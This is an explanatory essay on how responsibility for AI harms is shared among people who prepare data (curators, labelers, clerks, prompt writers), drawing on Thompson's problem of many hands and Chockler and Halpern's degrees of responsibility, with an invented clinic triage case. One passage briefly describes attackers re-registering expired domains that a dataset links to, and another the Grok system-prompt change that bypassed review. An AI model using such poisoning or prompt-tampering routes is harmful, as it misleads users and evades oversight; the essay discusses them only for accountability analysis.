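# Responsibility of the People Who Prepare Inputs for AI Systems

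## Who prepares inputs for AI systems, and what it means to hold them responsible

People prepare much of the data that AI systems learn from and act on. An *input preparer* is anyone who selects, labels, enters, writes or submits such data. The term covers a person who chooses images or texts to train a model, a radiologist who outlines tumors on scans for a research dataset, a receptionist who enters a date of birth, and a person who sends in a letter or form that a system reads.

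When an AI system causes harm, people usually look first to the company that built it, the organization that used it or the person assigned to check its output. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) lists data scientists, designers, programmers, safety engineers, users, operators, public officials and corporate managers as examples of individuals who may be relevant. The list does not include labelers or data-entry staff. Although it is meant only to give examples, it fairly reflects where attention goes.

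### The people along the pipeline

The *curator* decides which data go into a dataset or document collection. In medicine this is often specialist work. *AI Model Passport* (2025), a framework for tracing data and models in health care, assigns it to domain experts, who clean, filter and annotate the data. The framework also records their years of experience, on the grounds that expertise often affects the quality of the dataset and therefore of the model.

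A curator of web data may never hold the material. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes between people who create data, people who host it, people who define a collection and people who select a collection to use. Someone who defines a web-scale collection may publish only a list of links, and the people who wrote the linked pages may not know they have contributed to it.

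Curators also depend on what data can be collected. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organizations, including a product owner who worked with vehicle crash data. The worst crashes destroy the recording hardware, so a team could study 10,000 crashes, the product owner said, and still lack the 10% that make up 95% of the fatal accidents.

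The *labeler*, or annotator, attaches categories, ratings or preferred answers to the data. The work ranges from naming the plant in a photograph to choosing the better of two chatbot replies. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first from a mass of curated but unlabeled text, then from examples that people have labeled, and then from people's rankings of the models' answers. Some labelers are doctors or lawyers working on material from their own field, but most are generalists whom companies hire through online platforms, often without telling them what the labels are for.

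The *author of the labeling instructions* makes decisions that are easy to overlook. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of annotation teams. One interviewee, who had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, had to decide whether three references to the same thing in one exchange counted once or three times. The team chose larger units of text because labelers would then agree more often. As a result, the count left out repetition, which may well sway a jury, even though no labeler had made a mistake.

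Harvey and colleagues sort bad labels into five categories by cause, which helps in judging whether the labeler is to blame. Only one category, error, covers labelers who failed to follow the instructions. In the other four, the instructions did not settle the case, the data did not contain the answer, the answer depended on personal values, or the label came from the wrong kind of labeler (for example, an AI model in a task meant to capture human preferences).

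Teams often ask several labelers about the same item and keep the majority answer. This protects against one person's mistake but much less against a flaw in the instructions, since all the labelers may misread an unclear sentence in the same way. Their high agreement will then make the wrong label look reliable.

The instructions may not have a single author either. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts on labeling for automated driving. One described requirements that start with the carmaker, pass through suppliers and reach the labelers incomplete or altered. Another had worked with a list of object classes from the United States that did not include trams, so a labeler who saw one would have had no correct class to choose.

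Once the system is running, the *data-entry worker* records new facts for it to read, as a clerk does when filling in a patient record. Sheh and Geappen imagine a hospital that connects a chatbot for its doctors to live admissions data and records. This makes the hospital a creator of the system's data, and they warn that such systems often need cleaner data than human readers do. A doctor may recognize an obvious error that the software processes as correct. AI may also supply some of the clerk's text, since a routine update could add an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard to the tablet without the clerk realizing it.

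The *writer of standing instructions* composes the text, usually called the system prompt, that a system receives with every request and that sets how it should behave. Sheh and Geappen assign control of this text to the integrator, the party that sets the software up. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an employee had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company added that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. The episode therefore raises the questions of who wrote the change and why the review did not stop it.

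The last group is the *outsiders* whose emails, web pages or forms the system reads. They may have no contract with the people who built or run the system, and may not know that software will read what they write. Most mean no harm, but Sheh and Geappen describe attackers who re-register expired web domains that a dataset still links to and put their own content there. For systems that look things up on the web while they work, Sheh and Geappen suggest that a hospital could restrict which sources the system may consult.

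### Training data and input data

Curators of training sets, labelers and the people who write labelers' instructions work on *training data*, which a model learns from before deployment. Data-entry workers mostly supply *input data*, which a running system receives and uses to produce an output. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction.

The difference matters because training adjusts a model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's answers come close to the labels. The model then uses those parameters to calculate every later output, even if the company archives the labels. A mistake in the training data can therefore affect everyone the system deals with, although one wrong label among many thousands may shift the parameters too little to notice. Systematic errors are a greater worry because they lead models to learn incorrect patterns, as one of the industry experts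 who reviewed the findings of Saeeda and colleagues warned. By contrast, a mistake in input data usually affects only one case, and correcting the entry fixes the next output.

Training mistakes are also harder to trace. An engineer described a "pixel to torque" problem to Gopinath and colleagues, in which it is hard to know whether the camera image, the training data or something inside the model caused a self-driving car to act wrongly. Deleting the bad data doesn't undo its effect either. Another interviewee gave the example of a straight line fitted through many people's data, which still predicts a person after that person's point is removed.

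The distinction between the two kinds of data is not sharp, however. Standing instructions are input data because they leave the parameters alone, yet they accompany every request, so one edit at xAI could affect replies to many users. Some AI agents keep notes from one task to the next, and an architect in the same interviews described a coding agent that responded strangely until someone cleared its corrupted memory. Input data can also become training data. If a clinic's supplier retrains its model on last year's records, the clerk who typed them becomes a preparer of training data without doing anything new. The category is therefore only a first guide for judging a mistake, and it is better to ask how many outputs the data will affect and for how long.

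### Four senses of "responsible"

Calling someone responsible for a harm can mean several things. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O."

*Causal responsibility* means that A was a cause of O, though not necessarily the only or most important one. Under their NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), A's act was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Suppose a clerk mistypes a blood pressure, the software gives that figure great weight, and a reviewer misses the error. If the three together put a patient in the wrong place in a queue, and no two of them would have done so, all three were causes.

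*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues hold that such a responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Ordinary office arrangements can fail this standard, as when a clerk is told both to meet an hourly quota of records and to double-check each one.

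*Legal liability* means that the law can punish A or make A pay compensation. In common-law countries, the main basis for liability is negligence. It requires that A owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Most crimes require a mental element such as intention or recklessness.

*Moral responsibility* has two levels. An outcome is attributable to a person if they were a cause of it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They are accountable, and so deserve resentment or a demand for an apology, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people generally owe one another.

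On this account, causal responsibility is necessary for both liability and moral attributability but sufficient for neither. People so readily infer the other two from causal responsibility that NHS England, as Porter and colleagues note, advised its patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot be liable or morally responsible because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. An inquiry that ends with the software's wrong output is therefore incomplete.

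Here, *blame* means a judgment that someone is at fault for what happened, and *duty* means a requirement to do, check or prevent something. A labeler who faithfully followed a bad instruction may deserve no blame, but it may still be sensible to require labelers to report instructions that do not fit the case in front of them. Sometimes nobody failed in a duty because nobody had one. Gopinath and colleagues found that teams owned their own sources, models or checks but no role owned the chain connecting them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. The fault may then lie with whoever had the power to assign the checking and did not. This gap in responsibility is one form of what philosophers call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for what many produced together.

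People also tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues agree that the driver was negligent, but they object that others escaped liability. The usual remedy is to look further up the chain, but people further up do not always have more power. A clerk is upstream of a nurse and may be just as easy to single out, because an electronic record often shows who typed what.

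### An invented case: the clinic

This invented case will serve as the running example. A clinic uses an AI tool to rank waiting patients by urgency. The company that built the tool trained it on past cases. Three labelers voted on the urgency of each one, and the majority answer became the label. At the clinic, a clerk types in patients' records, and outside doctors send letters, which the tool also reads. A nurse reviews the ranking. The tool ranks one patient too low, and the patient comes to harm while waiting.

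| Person | Role | Kind of data | Likely reach of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee who chose the past cases | Curator | Training data | Potentially every ranking |
| Company employee who defined "urgent" for the labelers | Author of labeling instructions | Training data | Potentially every ranking |
| The three labelers | Labelers | Training data | Similar patients, if the mistake recurs across cases |
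| Technician who configured the tool | Writer of standing instructions | Input data, repeated each time | Every ranking until someone changes the text |
| The clerk | Data-entry worker | Input data | One patient, and her neighbors in the queue |
| The outside doctors | Outsiders | Input data | One patient, and the patient's neighbors in the queue |

The table includes the neighbors because a letter that moves one patient up the ranking moves someone else down. The nurse is not in the table because she prepares no data, but she is the person closest to the harm.

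The preprint of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes an invented accident in an order that also suits the clinic. A crewless ship loses contact with its remote operator and switches to autonomous mode. Its badly maintained cameras are crusted with salt, it fails to classify another vessel in time, and sailors die in the collision. The analysis first sets out the causes without ranking them, then asks who had which role, and only then turns to liability and moral responsibility. This order matters for the operator, whose failure to send a steering signal was part of the causal chain but is not morally attributable to them, because the lost connection put it outside their control. Failing to raise an alarm might be morally attributable to them. The example gives legal duties to the operator, the ship's owner and the firms that supplied the ship, its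 sensors, its software and its communications, but does not mention whoever labeled the pictures of obstacles.

Suppose the clerk at the clinic left out a line about chest pain, and the labelers had marked similar cases as routine because their instructions did not mention them. Both may be causes, but blame also depends on whether the clerk had time to reread the record and whether the labelers had any way to report the gap, so one could be excused and the other not. These facts could also show that the clinic or the company should have arranged a check that neither had in place. A full account would therefore cover what everyone in the case is to blame for and what each should have had to check.

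## The problem of many hands

At least nine people contributed to the ranking that harmed the patient at the clinic: two company employees, three labelers, a technician, a clerk, an outside doctor and a nurse. Each can blame the other eight. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands while writing about government. Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that officials can still be personally responsible for a decision, no matter how many of them contribute to it.

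### Thompson's case for personal responsibility

One common response is to blame whoever is at the top. Thompson thinks this distorts the idea of responsibility. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) points out that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for other responsible people often stops there. If the clinic's director apologized and the matter ended, nobody would ask why the labelers' instructions left out chest pain.

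Another response is to blame the organization as a whole. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) accepts that the law may fine organizations and objects only to stopping there. If the organization alone is responsible, its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each did. A labeler who reported the gap in the instructions would be judged the same as a manager who ignored the report. Individual members will also suffer many of the consequences of any penalty, and individual officials will have to carry out the reforms.

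Thompson therefore assesses each person's responsibility separately. A person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Causation is only a threshold, but ignorance and compulsion come in degrees, so one person can be more responsible than another. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) adds that such comparisons do not require compensation to be divided in the same proportions.

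Assigning responsibility among many people is mostly a matter of judging their excuses. Thompson argues that people in large organizations are not excused by being replaceable. If "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" excused one person, it would excuse each possible replacement in turn, and nobody would be responsible. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. So a labeler who knowingly marks urgent cases as routine is not excused because another worker would have taken the job.

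Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because strong incentives to finish quickly put safety at risk. A manager who pays labelers by the item is in much the same position. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their range of options, and Thompson asks which options they realistically had. A clerk with an hourly quota may have had only two, to skip the second reading or to miss the quota, while whoever set the quota had more.

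Thompson devised these tests for officials, who have some authority and ought to know how their organizations tend to fail. When the tests are applied to people who prepare inputs, they will often shift blame toward managers, because labelers and clerks usually know less and can change less. But a labeler who knowingly gives wrong answers is still to blame under these tests.

Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. Thompson notes that after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, investigators might have found no individual who caused "the environmental harm," but they could look for people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, there may be no single person who caused "the patient's harm," but one person left out the line about chest pain.

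He concedes that even after all this, the damage can exceed the sum of the individual faults. He proposes appointing overseers who monitor how the organization works, recommend changes, and take the blame if they neglect this task. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine. The scheme adds more hands, as he admits, but their responsibilities are more precisely defined.

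Thompson does not offer this as a substitute for finding out who did what. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and its report used phrases such as "information was not shared." Thompson objects that a reformer could not tell from such phrases whose job to redesign.

### From government to software and machine learning

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, extended the problem to software in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She used "accountability" to mean people stepping forward to answer for harm they are to blame for, and she listed many hands as one of four barriers to it. The other three are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while denying liability for it.

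*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) explains that Nissenbaum, one of its coauthors, found many hands at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions. Within a company, separate groups of engineers write separate parts. The finished program may depend on other programs, and it runs on hardware that can fail too.

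The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a classic example. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them eventually died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Any one of these failures might not have killed anyone on its own. According to the entry, this does not remove moral responsibility, since many of the people involved could have acted differently.

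Cooper and colleagues count the people who handle data among the many hands in machine learning. They describe a pipeline that starts with formulating the problem, a step that includes collecting, selecting or curating a dataset. Other people then choose a type of model, train many versions, pick the one that scores best, and monitor it in use. Bias can enter with the choice of dataset and grow during the later steps. Developers often start from a model that another company has trained, which is itself the work of many hands.

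Cooper and colleagues would hold dataset creators accountable for their part, alongside model developers, system designers, vendors and operators. This list clearly includes curators but omits labelers and data-entry workers, and it would be a stretch to call a hospital clerk a dataset creator.

Their update of the "bugs" barrier also matters for input preparers. They imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. If it is, the developers can present every missed cancer as part of the expected error. But suppose a third of the misses come from images that someone labeled carelessly. Better checking could have prevented those misses, but because the overall accuracy is as expected, neither the patient nor the labeler's employer would have any reason to look for the fault.

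### Separate firms, each with a partial view

Thompson's officials worked for the same government. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that AI products increasingly come from a chain of separate organizations, linked by the data that flows between them. A home thermostat may rely on data from a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that other people own. A company that adds AI to its product often sends data to another firm's servers and gets an answer back. That other firm controls the model and can change it at any time.

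No one is in overall charge of such a chain, and its members may never have decided to work together. The chain can also change from one use to the next. In one of their examples, a service detects a face in a video and passes the image to a second service, which identifies the person. The result may trigger a third, which raises an alert. Someone investigating an error may have to find out which firms took part that time before asking what any of them did wrong.

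Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the limit of what an organization can see. It generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but may know nothing beyond that. The firm that trains a model often does not know where customers will use it, and the customers usually do not know how the firm trained or tested it, so there may be nobody who knows enough about both the model's training and its use to assess the risks.

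Suppose the company behind the clinic's tool hired its labelers through a contractor, as AI companies often do. The clinic knows the company and might learn the contractor's name, but it probably can't identify the labelers. A labeler knows the contractor but may never hear of the clinic. The clerk works in the same building as the people investigating. If the clinic investigates only what it can see, it will find the clerk's omission and miss the instructions given to the labelers, even if those instructions did more harm.

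Better records within each firm would help only partly, because an investigator also needs to know how the firms connect. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between organizations and requiring AI providers to ask customers about their purposes, as banks do, but they warn that such questions reveal only a step or two of the chain. They also caution against treating every firm in the chain alike, since some hardly affect the outcome while others determine most of it. A few large cloud companies appear in so many chains, and depend so little on any one customer, that they can largely dictate terms.

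### Somebody else's job

Developers can also narrow their own view. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies. Their jobs ranged from machine learning engineer to project manager, and all but one identified as men. Widder and Nafus did not list any labelers or data-entry workers.

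Most of the participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they tended to think that someone else, almost always outside their own team, should deal with it. A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models saw no particular way to abuse it. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. An engineer who had built a translation demo from existing parts did not take full responsibility for them and believed that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. One participant said that nobody had given him time in his week for such questions.

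Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that a programmer can use without understanding their inner workings. Large programs would be very hard to write without modularity, but programmers who work this way also learn to treat whatever lies outside their own part as given, including the people the software will affect. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company that served defense clients was relieved that program managers stood between him and the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects."

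People talk about data in the same way. The translation engineer said that "the data input was taken from official available sources," as though nobody had chosen it. Widder and Nafus noticed that participants often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently, much as the September 11 commission did. A student building cancer-detection software did not know how the X-ray machine had produced his images, so he could not judge the limits of his dataset. More documentation might not have helped him, because he lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

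In a contrasting case from Widder and Nafus's study, a client asked a participant's team to track the movements of garment workers and called the project "object tracking." The participant watched the training videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would have counted their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only one who looked at the data. If so, the person closest to the inputs was best placed to see the harm, but she felt able to resist only by delaying the work.

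Twenty-seven interviews can show that a way of thinking exists and how people arrive at it, but not how common it is, especially since Widder and Nafus found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals. The interviews also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and engineers may since have grown more used to questions about harm. Most importantly, the study explains why people fail to step forward but does not establish whether they deserve blame, because a person who sincerely believes that something is not their responsibility can be wrong.

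### The argument that nobody is to blame

Many hands can seem to lead to a stronger conclusion. Applied to the clinic, the argument runs as follows:

1. If anyone is to blame for the patient's harm, it is one of the people who contributed to it, since software is not a moral agent.
2. A person is to blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen harm of that kind, and fell short of some duty or standard of care.
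3. Each contributor fails to meet at least one of these conditions.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for the patient's harm.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The division of work described above supports premise 3. So does a separate idea, the *responsibility gap*, a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his 2004 argument, as computer technologies become more complex and people have less direct control over them, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the technologies do.

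*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes gaps in responsibility for AI to people rather than machines. It argues that the gaps arise because institutions fail to set out who is responsible for what, and that better institutions could close them. In the legend of the Golem, one rabbi brings a clay servant to life, so everyone knows who is responsible for its conduct. An AI system, by contrast, involves engineers, data curators, executives, procurement officers, regulators and users.

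Premise 3 is also a claim about every contributor, so a single exception defeats it. Neither the number of people involved nor the complexity of the software can establish it. Someone has to examine the curator, the labelers, the clerk and the rest one by one. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) make the related point that it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility must fall short in cases of joint action. On Thompson's account of excuses, an exception is fairly likely, because managers who ignored a probable kind of mistake cannot plead that they did not foresee the particular mistake that occurred.

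Premise 1 assumes that only individuals can be to blame. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose view Braham and van Hees describe, holds that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. If he is right, the company or the clinic might be to blame even if all nine people had good excuses. But Thompson's worry would remain, because individuals would still bear much of any penalty.

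Other writers challenge premise 2. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, who denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. People hold one another responsible in several ways, and a case that rules out one may leave others open. For example, a labeler who could not have foreseen the harm might not deserve resentment, but the clinic could still ask for the reasons behind a label and expect a change in future. This seems right, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame in the sense of being at fault, so a defender of the argument could accept all of it.

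*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to them. Armies could then settle in advance who will answer for a weapon. Whether the idea works for input preparers depends heavily on the assignment being fair, because a contractor could write into its terms that labelers answer for every error, and the labelers would have little chance to refuse. It is safer to read the proposal as a way of assigning duties, which can later justify blame if the person had the means to fulfill them.

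The argument's conclusion is also limited to blame for the patient's harm. Even if nobody is to blame for that, the clerk may be to blame for omitting a symptom, and a manager for ignoring a labeler's question. These are smaller faults, but an investigation can still find and respond to them.

### No one to blame, or no way to tell who

People often say "nobody was responsible" when they mean that nobody could work out who was. Suppose one of the three labelers clicked through the cases without reading them, and the company kept only the majority answer. Someone was careless, but the company can no longer tell which labeler it was. Nobody would be responsible if instead all three labelers had worked carefully from instructions based on the best medical advice of the time, which did not yet recognize the patient's symptom as dangerous, and everyone else had done their job properly too.

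One way to tell an accident from a case where the evidence of fault is missing is to imagine a complete record of what everyone did and knew. If the record would show that someone was at fault, the problem is missing evidence. If it would show only reasonable conduct, the harm was an accident, and the clinic should concentrate on helping the patient and changing the instructions. When evidence is missing, that may itself be someone's fault. A company that discards individual labels, knowing that labelers sometimes rush, is responsible for not knowing who was at fault and cannot easily use its ignorance as an excuse.

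Researchers disagree about how often the evidence can be recovered. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing harm through models built on other models is a technical challenge that researchers can address. Cobbe and colleagues expect the problems of the accountability horizon to be hard to solve. The two views are compatible, since a company may be able to trace its own pipeline but have no access to its supplier's. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises the same practical objection to the proposal that investigators of automated-car accidents should look for the key people involved. The proposal may be correct in theory, but the cars often come from networks of developers with no clear hierarchy.

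Thompson's remainder is a third possibility. Even if a complete record shows that several people each made a small mistake, those mistakes together may seem too slight for the harm they did. It would be wrong to exaggerate one person's fault to match the patient's injury, although the pressure to do so can be strong.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the position of the person who gives way under that pressure a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

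An operator of the Therac-25 would also have been easy to blame. She testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she had got used to ignoring them, and so she failed to notice an overdose. Her inattention was a cause, but the people who designed the messages had trained her to ignore them. A person in a crumple zone can still be at fault, though, as the negligent safety driver in the Uber crash was.

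Elish's operator is close to the harm, whereas an input preparer may be far upstream. But whether someone takes the blame seems to depend less on distance than on whether others can identify the person and whether the person can answer back. The clinic's clerk, whose name is on the record, could easily be blamed as the operator is, because "the clerk left out the chest pain" is a simpler story than one about labeling instructions. Suppose the form had no field for symptoms and the clinic expected clerks to add them in a comment box. Whoever designed the form would then have partly caused the clerk's omission, but the designer's name would not appear beside the entry. Experiments on blame can test whether people really do blame clerks this readily.

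Paperwork can put contractors in a similar position. Several of Widder and Nafus's participants described teams that gave ethics tasks to contractors or other low-status staff because, as one put it, "every task can be a trap." In one team, a contractor wrote the first *model card*, a document that describes a model's uses and limits. If the card omitted a flaw in the training data, the contractor would be its author on record, even if the engineers had never mentioned the flaw.

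Individual labelers are harder to identify, because the clinic does not know their names and the company may not have kept their individual answers. The company can still blame them as a group by attributing a failure to "annotator error". This holds no individual labeler responsible, but it draws attention away from the people who wrote the instructions, set the pay and decided how much checking to do. The labelers might lose the contract without learning what went wrong. Blaming "the training data" is even vaguer and lets the curator avoid blame too.

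## Causal contribution: how much one person's input mattered

An investigator who looks beyond "annotator error" and identifies the individual labels still has to decide how much each one mattered. The usual approach is the *counterfactual test*, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. Under this test, a person's act was a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

The test works well for the clinic's clerk. If the tool would have ranked the patient near the top had the record mentioned chest pain, and the nurse would have accepted that ranking, then the omission was a cause of the harm. With input data, a technician can sometimes run the test rather than imagine it, by adding the missing line and ranking the patients again. This is possible only if the clinic has kept the same version of the tool, the same standing instructions and the rest of that day's queue. If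 the tool's answers vary from one run to the next, the technician will need many runs and will learn only how much the omission changed the patient's chance of a high ranking.

### When several people make the same mistake

The test works much less well for the labelers. Suppose all three marked an urgent past case as routine. If any one of them had answered correctly, the label would still have been wrong by a vote of 2–1. According to the test, then, none of the three caused the wrong label, even though their votes alone determined it.

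Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the problem with an election that Mr. B wins 11–0. No single vote made a difference, yet the voters elected him. In another example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later if she hadn't thrown. The counterfactual test therefore wrongly implies that Suzy didn't cause the bottle to break.

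Similarly, suppose the clinic's tool opens an outside doctor's letter only if the clerk has left the symptom field empty. The clerk types the wrong symptom, and the unopened letter contains the same mistake. Without the clerk's entry, the tool would have read the letter and produced the same ranking. Under the test, the clerk's entry is therefore not a cause of the ranking, even though the tool acted on that entry alone.

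The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern build on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some altered version of the situation. If five of Mr. B's voters had switched sides, each of the remaining six would have been decisive, so every vote for him was a cause. A further condition rules out Billy's throw. The throw would have to be enough to break the bottle even with the events in between kept as they really were, and his rock never hit the bottle.

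The NESS test leads to the same conclusion about the labelers. Any two wrong labels are enough for a wrong majority, and each is necessary for the pair to be enough, so all three labelers were causes. But both approaches only classify each labeler as a cause or not, so they don't distinguish a labeler in a unanimous vote from one whose label decided a close vote.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turn this difference into a number. A person's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

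1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's act decisive. If the act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

When all three labelers are wrong, one of them would have to change their answer before either of the others could reverse the result. So k is 1, and each labeler has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. When the vote is 2–1 for the wrong answer, either labeler in the majority could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The labeler who answered correctly has a degree of 0. If 199 labelers all gave the same wrong answer, 99 would have to switch before another labeler could reverse the result, so each would have a degree of 0.01.

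These are degrees of responsibility for the wrong label, not for the patient's injury, since the model also learned from many other labels.

Having more people involved does not always lower each person's degree of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses the example of a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If either alone would have started the fire, each has a degree of 1/2. If the wood was so wet that it took both, each has a degree of 1. The mistyped blood pressure example is like the wet wood case, because the harm needed all three of its causes. A reviewer who misses the clerk's error therefore does not reduce the clerk's degree, but extra labelers who repeat another labeler's error can reduce that labeler's degree.

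The result also depends on which factors the investigator includes. Halpern points out that if a causal model of someone's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking cannot turn out to be a cause. Labeling instructions are also easy to leave out. If the model includes only the three labels, each labeler has a degree of 1/2. But if it also includes the instructions, and clearer ones would have led all three labelers to the right answer, then changing the instructions alone would have corrected the label. Whoever wrote them therefore has a degree of 1, twice that of any labeler. Halpern sees this dependence on the model as a strength, because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better. However, an investigator who never asked about the instructions can hold the wrong people responsible even after a careful calculation.

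The model also includes ideas about proper conduct. Halpern notes that people are more inclined to call something a cause if it departs from what is normal, and that legal standards help decide what is normal. A court may treat a seat belt as a cause of a death if it was weaker than the law required, but if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, people will blame the circumstances of the crash instead. A labeler who followed the company's instructions is like the belt that met the standard. This fits most people's intuitions, but the result is less useful as independent evidence of fault because it already depends on a judgment about conduct.

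Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the measure is crude. Someone whose vote decides an election 1–0 has a degree of responsibility of 1. So does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, who might reasonably reply that 99 other people voted the same way. They suggest "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Halpern also considers a version in which the degree falls much faster, as 1/2<sup>k</sup>. For the 11–0 vote, this would give each voter 1/32 instead of 1/6.

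Another option is to weight contributions by size, so that a curator who supplied 900 bad images would bear more responsibility than one who supplied 100. But Halpern doubts that weights always help. If one voter with eight votes and another with three together defeat a rival with ten, many people would hold both fully responsible, since neither could have won alone. It seems best to use degrees of responsibility to compare people within one case and not to read much into the exact fractions.

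The measure may be more useful for preventing harm than for judging it. Chockler and Halpern observe that a system tolerates faults better if no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. A clinic could look for any single entry that would change a patient's ranking and ask for a second source to confirm it. The clerk's degree of 1 would then be a reason to change the form, whether or not the clerk was at fault.

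### Degree of blame

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing the facts, but a labeler answering a question does not know what the other two will say. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

Suppose a labeler gives a wrong answer. Beforehand, the labeler thought there was a 0.5 chance that both colleagues would be right, a 0.3 chance that exactly one would be wrong and a 0.2 chance that both would be. If both are right, they outvote the labeler and the label is correct, so the labeler's degree of responsibility for a wrong label is 0. If one is wrong, the degree is 1, and if both are wrong, it is 1/2. The degree of blame is

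0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.4.

The answer stays at 0.4 however the other two actually vote. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the contrast between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After they all fire, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But if each thought the live bullets equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

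This calculation can assign too little blame to careless people. A labeler who is certain that both colleagues will answer correctly has a degree of blame of 0 because, given that belief, their own wrong answer would do no damage. If all three labelers click through the cases without reading them, each certain that the other two will answer correctly, the label may well be wrong, yet each labeler's degree of blame is 0.

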